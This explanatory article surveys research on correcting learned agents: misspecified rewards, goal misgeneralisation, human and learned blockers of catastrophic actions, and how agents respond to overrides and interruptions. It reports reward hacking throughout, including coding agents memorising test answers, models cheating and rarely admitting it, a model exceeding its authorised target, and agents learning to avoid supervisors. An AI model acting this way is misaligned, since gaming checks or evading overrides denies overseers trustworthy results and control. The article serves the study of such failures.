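# Human steering of learned agents when the reward is wrong or the goal changes

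## Why a trained agent may need correcting

Steering a learned agent means intervening while it learns or works to guide it towards the desired behaviour, without redesigning and rerunning its training. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, the controller of a robot arm or a language model that edits code. Training favours whatever behaviour earned a high score, which may not be what the user wants. The user's wishes or surroundings may also change after training, when the agent is already in use.

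Most of these agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical scores for the results, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often.

### How an agent learns from reward

The *state* of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is its current situation, such as its position, its battery charge and the dirt its sensors register. An *action* is something it can do, such as drive forward, turn, switch on the suction or empty the bin. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Many policies give a probability to every available action and then draw one. The *reward function* is the formula that scores the robot's actions, and training makes the robot maximise the score. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and an *episode* is a complete run.

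What the robot maximises is a sum over time, which turns out to matter a good deal for people who write rewards. The sum is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 now. At γ = 0.8, the same reward is worth about 0.11 if it arrives after only 10 steps.

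The *action value* of a move is the return the agent can expect if it makes that move in its present state and follows its policy from then on. Suppose the last unit of dirt is three moves away, collecting it earns one point, and γ is 0.9. If the policy is to drive straight to the dirt, the first move earns nothing immediately but has an action value of 0.81, because the point comes with the third move and γ discounts it twice. A first move in the opposite direction adds two moves, so its action value is only 0.66. Differences like this let an agent learn moves that are rewarded only later.

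*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a language model inside a program that runs the tools the model requests and returns the results, in a loop, until the task ends. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning too, often rewarding them for passing a set of software tests.

*Test time* is the period after training, when the agent is in use. By then the policy is often *frozen*, meaning its parameters (the numbers inside the neural network) no longer change.

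### Wrong rewards, new surroundings, new wishes

An agent that has learned its task well can still behave badly, for three reasons. Its reward function may be *misspecified*, so the behaviour that scores highest is not what the people concerned want. It may meet a *state shift*, a difference between the situations it was trained in and those it is used in, as when a vacuum robot that learned on bare floors drives on to a thick rug. Or there may be a *goal shift*, a difference between the goal it was trained for and the goal the user has now. For example, the robot's owner has a new baby and wants the robot to stay out of one bedroom in the afternoon, but it keeps cleaning there as it was trained to.

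The right correction depends on why the agent failed. If the reward is misspecified, more training makes matters worse because the policy gets better at the wrong thing. After a state shift, more training in the new surroundings may be enough, without changing the reward. After a goal shift, the old reward is out of date, and the user may be the only person who knows what should replace it. These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, and users often misjudge why an agent failed.

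The vacuum robot is also a common example of a misspecified reward. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) mentions one that throws dust back into a clean room so that it can go on cleaning. Suppose a room holds 10 units of dirt, an episode lasts 100 steps, and the robot earns 1 point for each unit it collects. A robot that cleans the room once and stops earns 10 points, while one that empties its bin onto the floor and collects the dirt again every 20 steps collects five loads and earns 50.

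Dumping still earns more than cleaning once when rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.99, with the loads discounted by 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps, cleaning once is worth about 8.2 points and dumping about 28.5. Both policies collect the same first load, and every later load adds reward, so dumping earns more at any discount factor above zero.

Researchers use the term *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, for cases where an agent earns a high reward without doing the intended task. For instance, an agent playing the Atari game Road Runner raised its score by getting itself killed. DeepMind (2020) pointed out that the learning algorithm has worked properly in such cases, and that the fault lies in how someone specified the task. A better algorithm would find such exploits sooner.

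An obvious fix is to subtract one point for every unit of dirt the robot dumps. Four dumps then subtract 40 points, which lowers the undiscounted total for dumping to 10, the same as for cleaning without dumping. The penalty therefore has to be larger. Two points a unit lowers the total to −30, which removes the incentive for this particular exploit. But the designer can add the penalty only after seeing the robot dump its dirt or imagining that it would.

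### Reward hacking in current models

Language-model agents have behaved very much like the dumping robot. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid-based safety tests into text. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent is meant to travel round a circuit, and arrow tiles along the way give reward. After step 36 of one run, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, repeatedly stepped on to an arrow tile, collected the reward and stepped back. It continued even after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning.

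The prompt gave the model only the grid, its own position and the available moves, and didn't tell it to complete laps. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether this omission mattered, using a different model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct. When they stated the goal, its score on a hidden measure of real progress rose from −9 to 22, so the missing instruction explained part of the failure. A reasoning model from the same family reached 48 without any stated goal. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, and the gap between visible and hidden reward widened.

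In programming work the visible reward is usually a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked. A second, hidden set combined the same features as a real user would. The paper measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not vanish, and it tended to grow with the size of the program. Among programs whose reference solution exceeded 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 percentage points. In place of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

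That measure also counts honest failures. An agent that builds parts that don't work together shows the same gap as an agent that memorises answers. Counting only deliberate exploits gives much lower figures. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) audited 2,912 runs by fourteen models on long engineering tasks and found attempted exploits in 38 runs, or 1.3%. The models included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4. The highest rate for a single model was 5.3%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

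The rate depends heavily on the test, and hard tasks seem to make the behaviour more common. Gui gave coding models 20 difficult tasks in an environment sealed so that the answers could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Newer models can do better. In an OpenAI evaluation built around difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

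A supervisor cannot rely on asking an agent whether it cheated, so a person or another program has to examine the agent's behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put this question to models that had taken part in its tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat in some runs, and that the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

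### A right reward and a wrong goal

An agent trained with a correct reward function may still pursue the wrong goal when its surroundings change. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, so it matched the intended goal exactly. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

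The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent dodged obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had always led to the same 10 points, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the coin the *intended objective* and the right-hand end the *behavioural objective*. They call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it pursues the wrong goal there.

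They distinguish this from a failure of capability, where the agent dies or gets stuck. An observer can easily see that a robot is stuck, but one that moves briskly and avoids every obstacle looks fine until somebody checks where it is going. Its competence also lets it do more damage on the way.

Counting collected coins can also hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) later repeated the experiment, and its agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Most of those coins evidently lay on the agent's path to the right, and when one did not, the agent ran past it.

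A little variety in training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training, and their agent could then find coins anywhere. More generally, the main worry in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) is an agent trained on levels that almost never distinguish the true goal from its stand-in, then used on levels that almost always do.

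The remedy therefore works when a designer knows which coincidence to remove, which can be hard to guess. In another of the 2022 experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape.

### What it takes to rewrite a reward

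The direct way to fix a misspecified reward is to write a better one. Someone has to notice the bad behaviour, trace it to a term in the reward formula, change that term, retrain the agent and check that the change has not created another loophole. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026), a position paper, estimates that this cycle takes days or weeks. It illustrates the work with an engineer who spends weeks tuning the rewards of furniture-assembling robots, which then collect points by picking up and dropping the same screw.

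Many researchers never write a reward function. Most report results on standard benchmarks that come with one, as Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whereas in a real application the choice of reward can determine whether the project succeeds. People who do write rewards mostly work by trial and error. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function that way. The survey appears in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), alongside an experiment that provides the best available evidence on how well experts design rewards.

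Thirty people from four American research universities took part. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, five were research master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had one hour to train an agent for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner, water is in another, and walls block some of the routes between them. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as many of an episode's 200 steps as possible without hunger.

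The participants had to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Experts were asked to write a reward function that would work in every layout. Of their final reward functions, 83% led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% therefore failed to specify the task.

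The participants thought aloud as they worked, which showed where many of the errors came from. About 83% of them ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed. One gave 1 point to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both, reasoning that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The ranking is sensible enough, but an agent adds up its rewards over time. If it stays at the water and drinks, it gets 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food risks thirst and a run of −1s on the way back. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever. Only 30% of the experts mentioned how rewards accumulate.

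Choosing reward functions by trial and error caused a second problem. The experts tried 4.1 reward functions on average. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 who tried several and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward function that did far better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded version scored 138,092 with such an algorithm, while its replacement scored 1,031. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance they produced at γ = 0.99 and again at γ = 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A reward function that works may therefore stop working when someone changes another training setting.

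The experts had one hour in one toy world, and real projects allow more time. But their task was easier in another respect, because they knew the exact measure of success. They could have used it unchanged as the reward (1 point whenever the agent is fed, 0 otherwise), since every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of them added to it or altered it. Someone who wants a robot to be "careful" around the furniture has no such measure.

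Skill in writing rewards may soon matter less. Su and colleagues expect language models to take over the work, and cite EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its functions outperformed human-written ones on 83% of the tasks. But the agent would still have to be retrained, and somebody would still have to describe the goal precisely. Su and colleagues list describing the goal as a difficulty, since an instruction to "cooperate" can mean several things. A *non-expert*, a user who may know the task thoroughly but has no training in machine learning or reward design, usually cannot retrain the agent.

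### Where a person can act instead

Gajcin and colleagues note that it is often easier to recognise bad behaviour than to write a reward that rules it out. Anyone who sees the vacuum robot tip its bin on to the carpet knows that something is wrong. A person can use that knowledge to make an *intervention*, which is any human input that changes what an agent does or learns while it is running.

A person can intervene most directly by changing the agent's action. In an *override*, another action replaces the one the agent chose, as when the owner blocks the command to empty the bin and sends the robot to its dock. An override is a *takeover* if the owner steers the robot by remote control for several steps and then hands control back. While the robot is still learning, a person can also change the reward, for example by pressing a button that deducts points whenever dust lands on the floor.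 They can also change the training data by adding trajectories in which a human drove the robot properly or by marking the episodes in which it dumped its dirt.

The owner can correct the robot in two further ways without changing its policy. If the policy takes an instruction as part of its input, the owner can type or say that the dust should stay in the bin. The owner can also adjust the policy's probabilities before an action is sampled from them. Suppose the policy gives dumping a probability of 0.7 and docking 0.3. A filter that divides the weight of dumping by ten leaves weights of 0.07 and 0.3. After these are rescaled to add up to 1, the robot docks about 81% of the time.

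How long a correction lasts depends mainly on whether it changes the policy's parameters. If the owner overrides a frozen policy at step 20, the robot will try to dump its dirt again at step 40, and the owner will have to step in again. Similarly, an instruction works only while it remains in the input, and a filter works only while it is running. An override can have a lasting effect if the robot is still learning and the training algorithm treats the override as a penalty or as an example of what to do in that state.

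A lasting correction is not always better than a temporary one. It can preserve hasty or mistaken interventions as well as good ones, and some wishes are temporary. For example, someone might keep a cleaning robot out of the spare room for a weekend because a guest is staying there. If the robot learns from that correction, it may still be skipping the room a month later.

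## Blocking dangerous actions while an agent learns Atari games

A reinforcement-learning agent normally finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. This is acceptable in a game, where a program can lose thousands of lives without hurting anyone, but not for a car that could hit pedestrians while learning to avoid them. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used three Atari games to test whether a person could block dangerous actions before they took effect, and whether a program could then learn from the person's decisions to do the blocking itself.

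An action is *catastrophic* here if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that drives too slowly while learning to drive is only performing badly. The overseer decides case by case whether to block an action or let it through, so nobody has to write a formula for the difference.

### A person between the agent and the game

At every step the overseer sees the state of the game and the action the agent proposes. A harmless action goes through. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one to the game in its place, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the usual reward. The replacement prevents the catastrophe, and the penalty makes the agent less likely to propose that action again. (Some other training methods have the agent copy the replacement action instead.)

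Meanwhile the system records every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer blocked it. The researchers use these records to train the *Blocker*, a neural network that imitates the overseer's decisions. Once the Blocker does well on labelled examples held back from its training, the overseer stops watching and the Blocker takes over permanently. A missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, so the threshold for blocking can start low enough to block anything faintly suspicious, then rise until the agent can learn the game.

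The Blocker also needs a replacement for each blocked action. In Pong it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement and removed the shot, and in Road Runner it made the agent choose again.

None of this depends on how the agent learns, because the overseer controls only what passes between the agent and the game. The idea comes from *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), two of whose authors also worked on the Atari experiment. In its framework, a *protocol program* sits between an agent and its environment and can change the states the agent observes, the actions that reach the environment or the rewards that come back. One example is a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move and gives the agent a reward of −200 or lower, at least as bad as falling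 in. The agent observes the penalty and its unchanged position but receives no signal that anyone intervened.

Researchers who try several learning algorithms on one task can therefore keep the same overseer, or the same Blocker, for all of them. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that a Blocker trained on one agent stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm. It also stopped an agent that they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this generality has drawbacks, since the agent can't ask the person a useful question and the person can't fit the advice to what the agent already knows.

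Abel and colleagues used no human in their own experiments. They tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified Pong, where they added a speed limit for the paddle and had a program check the speed. After 400,000 actions, an unblocked agent performed almost as well as a blocked one, but its total return over the whole period was about five times worse.

### Results in three games

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on Level 1. A person oversaw each new agent for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down to give them time to react. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

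The researchers compared these agents with agents trained without oversight, which caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. They also trained a baseline agent that was penalized for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them.

With blocking, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from one per 200 frames without oversight to one per 10,000, but this was still a failure because the goal was zero. At the lower rate, an agent would die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

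The blocked agents seemed to improve faster than the baseline agents, and they earned much higher rewards. Blocking could have made the games harder to learn, because an agent whose paddle goes up when it presses "down" is in effect playing by different rules.

### Why a penalty was not enough

The baseline agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them in any of the three games. A bigger penalty would probably not have helped in Pong or Road Runner, because the penalty already exceeded the agents' best episode return by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile. The comparison is weaker in Space Invaders because the learning algorithm used there clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so later rewards could in principle outweigh the penalty.

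In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced the problem to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on other things. (The name refers to the severity of the forgetting, not to catastrophic actions.) Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving penalties for going there. Training on other experience keeps changing the parameters on which the avoidance depends. Eventually the agent enters the forbidden zone, is penalized, and has to learn to avoid it again.

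The researchers tested this explanation by counting how often the blocked Pong agent attempted a catastrophe as they varied its learning rate and how it chose actions. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's parameters, so a rate of zero freezes the policy. The agent either sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities or always took the most probable one.

| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
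|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Drawn at random | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

While the agent was still learning, always taking the most probable action made catastrophic attempts more frequent, about one every 13 episodes instead of one every 80. This suggests that unlucky random draws were not the cause. Freezing the policy lowered the rate whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one. The probability that a trained Pong agent gave to a catastrophic action still moved between one in a billion and 0.3 long after the agent had mastered the game.

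The penalty changes the policy's parameters, but the change wears off. Although the person could stop supervising, the Blocker has to keep running for the agent to stay safe. Freezing the policy would end the forgetting, but the agent would also stop improving, and someone would have to avoid freezing it when the probability was near 0.3.

### Dying for points

Road Runner was harder partly because some deaths lead to a higher score. The agent mentioned earlier, which got itself killed to raise its score, was using what Saunders and colleagues call the *score exploit*. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent has to repeat part of Level 1, which it already plays well. It earns more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

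The reward is misspecified because points stand in for progress through the game, but the highest-scoring behaviour the agent has found so far is to die and return to Level 1. A player who had mastered Level 2 would presumably score more by going on, but the agent gets little practice at Level 2 because it keeps returning to Level 1.

The overseer can correct the reward without changing the score formula. Each time the overseer blocks a death, the agent receives a penalty, which lowers the effective reward for dying on Level 1 below anything the agent could earn in points. The overseer only has to recognise when the agent is about to die.

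Late in training, the agent found ways of dying that an early version of the Blocker did not detect. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. However, they made the correction only after the Blocker had failed, by which time a real catastrophe would already have happened.

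### How long a person has to watch

The time a person spends overseeing the agent is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations to label. Most of those observations are safe. The Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic examples, and the person has to sit through everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues therefore write the total as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per label, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough:

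0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio was low because an untrained agent blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Suppose the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, having trained in a similar game. They might still want a Blocker, since its good habits might not carry over perfectly. The sum then becomes

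0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days.

That is 110 days of round-the-clock oversight, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach a network not to let a paddle near the bottom of a screen. A faster overseer would not make the scheme practical. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, which still comes to two weeks around the clock. The person also has to watch for longer when the agent behaves better.

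The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left. After the overseer blocked it for shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it was safe from penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the Blocker had no examples of shots at them. The researchers estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they began some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

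Saunders and colleagues could change the start position in their game. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, would be harder. If walking off a ledge counted as a catastrophe, an agent of that period might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and a person would need at least a year to oversee those frames. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the scheme would not scale to more complex environments.

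### Does the overseer need any skill?

According to Saunders and colleagues, the overseer doesn't need to be good at the game, only to see a catastrophe coming and supply an action that prevents it. That seems right for these three games, but they chose the catastrophes to make it so. All of them are *locally avoidable*, meaning that a change of course at the last moment prevents them. For example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. But the error that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames earlier, so an overseer would have to be good at Pong to prevent lost points. Abel and colleagues had already illustrated this difficulty with a car. A slow car can brake just before an obstacle, but with a fast one the overseer has to recognise the danger well in advance.

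The experiment did not test non-experts either, since the overseers were Saunders and Sastry. Even their labels contained enough mistakes to matter. They also chose the size of the penalty, the Blocker's threshold and the replacement actions, and worked out why the Space Invaders agent was avoiding two of the barriers. A non-expert could perhaps have watched the agent, but probably could not have done this other work.

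A person with only rough knowledge of a task can still help. Abel and colleagues proved a small result about this. For example, suppose an overseer estimates the value of every action to within 5 points. The best action may look 5 points worse than it is, and another may look 5 points better, so the best action can appear up to 10 points behind. If the overseer blocks only actions that look more than 10 points worse than the one that looks best, the best action is never blocked. Any action that gets through is at most 20 points worse than the best, with 10 from the allowed gap and 5 from each error. This limit applies to a single choice, so an agent that keeps making poor choices can lose more over an episode. Very rough estimates would still be enough to block a catastrophic action that loses thousands of points.

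### Cutting the labour since 2025

As one remedy, Saunders and colleagues proposed letting the person take a break whenever the agent is far from danger, which requires a way to decide when to call the person back. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train a network to predict when an expert would step in. The expert watches only the first two runs. The network learns to give low scores to the expert's actions and high scores to agent actions that differ from them by more than a set margin. After that, the system calls the expert back when the score is unusually high, which happens less often as the agent comes to act like the expert. In a driving simulator, with expert attention limited to 2,000 steps, the agent completed 82% of its test drives, while two methods that needed the expert to watch throughout reached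 61% and 62%. However, the expert was another neural network, which doesn't get tired or distracted.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent can't safely ask its mentor for help less and less often. In the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also found that an agent can safely ask less if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, and if an action that is safe in one state is likely to be safe in similar states. Both the rate of asking and the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor can then fall towards zero.

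*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn a high reward. The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complicated. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the agent's total shortfall against its mentor grows with the number of steps T as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2). Leaving constants aside, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls to about 3% of its initial value after a million steps when n is 1, but only to 53% when n is 10. The algorithm must also measure perfectly how similar two states are, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one.

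Learning more from each correction can also save labour. In the system that Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) describe in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, a driver sees a forecast of where the simulated car will go if the agent repeats its current action. When the driver takes over, training treats the driver's action as better than the agent's in each of the next four predicted states as well. This assumes that the right correction stays the same for that long, and results got worse when the researchers extended the assumption much further ahead. With a real person at the controls, the agent reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for the best competing method. The person drove for 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 for the competing method, but still had to watch the whole time.

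Other researchers have removed the need for human labelling. Their agents are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces hand-labelled costs with a vision-language model that scores how safe a situation is against a rubric. The method reduced the accumulated safety cost by 57% on average. *SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a learned video model that predicts what would happen, including the chance of unwanted contact. The robot's real surroundings are at risk only from dangers that the model fails to predict.

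The largest reported reductions in human effort come from real robot arms, where an operator traditionally takes over whenever training goes wrong. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniIntervene* that operators spend most of their effort on robots that are in no danger but are not making progress. Their system detects stalled progress and steers the arm back to a more promising position, which reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, uses a scheduler that learns during training when to leave the robot alone and when to hand control to one of two automatic helpers. One helper follows a recorded demonstration, and the other follows a task-specific control program. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that people controlled 0.77% of steps across five tasks, compared with 54.03% under the standard method. Without the control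 program, success fell to zero on the two tasks they checked.

These percentages count the steps a person controls, but a person still has to be available to override the robot in an emergency. In Pong, the overseer blocked an action in about 0.6% of observations but had to watch for more than four hours.

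## What an agent learns from being overridden

When the Atari overseer blocked an action, the agent also received a penalty, which gave it a reason to stop proposing that action. Many overrides carry no penalty, such as when a supervisor briefly stops a robot or a safety program replaces one command with another, and training continues. The agent may then learn to avoid the supervisor, or it may keep choosing the same action as if nobody had intervened. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the outcome depends on how the learning algorithm values future actions.

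### The chosen action and the executed action

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the discount factor and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. The model assumes that the agent executes whatever action its policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt drop this assumption by adding one function:

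Pₐ(a | π, s)

A *modified-action Markov decision process* extends a Markov decision process with the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The policy π is the *virtual policy*. The probabilities with which the agent executes each action make up the *empirical policy*. Without overrides, the two policies are the same.

Suppose a robot's virtual policy at a doorway assigns probability 0.6 to going forward, 0.3 to turning left and 0.1 to turning right, and a supervisor forbids going forward. If the override removes that option and rescales the others, the empirical policy assigns 0.75 to turning left and 0.25 to turning right.

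Because Pₐ depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy network and halts the robot if something looks wrong. It covers causes unrelated to supervision too, such as a worn motor that sometimes fails to turn.

An agent could gain from taking Pₐ into account in two ways. It has an *adversarial state incentive* if it can get more reward by heading for states where overrides constrain it less, and an *adversarial policy incentive* if it can get more reward by shaping its policy to make an override less likely in its current state.

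### Four ways to value a route

A hypothetical delivery robot can take one of two routes. The short route goes through a corridor and gives a reward of 10 at the far end, but half the time a supervisor in the corridor replaces the robot's command to continue with a command to stop, which ends the run with a reward of 0. The detour gives a reward of 8, and nobody interrupts the robot there. Without discounting, the routes have the following values under the four objectives that Langlois and Everitt analyse.

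| Objective | Algorithm | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | 5 | 8 | Detour |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | 10 | 8 | Short route |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 8 | Short route |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 8 | Detour |

*Direct reward maximisation* compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. Evolution strategies, for instance, make random changes to a policy and favour the versions that score well. The short route earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so on average it earns less than the detour. A policy satisfies this objective exactly when it is the best policy with the overrides in force, so the agent has both incentives.

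Q-learning instead estimates the value of each action in each state, one step at a time. Its estimates settle when they satisfy the *Bellman optimality* equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, whether or not the agent will get to execute them. In the corridor, the robot learns that continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. When the supervisor stops it, the robot updates the value of stopping and leaves the value of continuing at 10. At the fork, it therefore values the short route at 10.

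Pₐ does not appear in the equation. The solution is the best policy for the same task without overrides, and the agent has neither incentive. This robot will keep walking into the supervisor and earn 5 on average, although it could earn 8.

All this holds only if the training record contains the action the robot executed. If it instead contained the command to continue, with a reward of 0 whenever the supervisor intervened, the estimated value of continuing would fall to 5, and the Q-learner would take the detour too.

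Sarsa resembles Q-learning but uses the value of an actual next action instead of the best one. With overrides, that next action could be either the one the policy would choose or the one the robot executes. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the policy's choice. Once the robot has learned to continue down the corridor, that choice is worth 10, and the algorithm reaches the same solution as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the executed action, so the corridor is worth the average of 10 and 0.

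Empirical Sarsa gives the correct value of an executed action when overrides may follow it, but the agent then picks its current action as if nobody could override it. The agent has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. For some kinds of override, Empirical Sarsa has no stable solution. For example, if an override applies only when the policy is certain to choose a particular action, that action can look best at any probability below 1 but not at 1.

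Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though, like Sarsa, it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns about the policy it follows. This contradicts earlier researchers' suspicion that an algorithm ignores overrides only if it is *off-policy*, like Q-learning, and can learn the best policy while following another.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach these solutions when they store a separate value for every state and action, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Overrides can prevent this exploration. If the supervisor stopped the robot every time, it would never reach the end of the corridor and never learn that the short route gives a reward of 10.

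### Why anyone would want an agent to ignore interruptions

People often interrupt an agent without wanting it to behave differently in future. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so a robot that takes them into account learns to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

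Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, however people interrupt it during training, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa does not. A slightly modified version of Sarsa, called Virtual Sarsa, does have it. They also proved a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Langlois and Everitt later extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any override that depends on the policy.

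The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the stop button must sometimes fail during training. For the idealised agent, the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t is at most 1 − 1/log(t + 1). After a million steps, about 7% of button presses would still fail. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the failure rate could drop faster.

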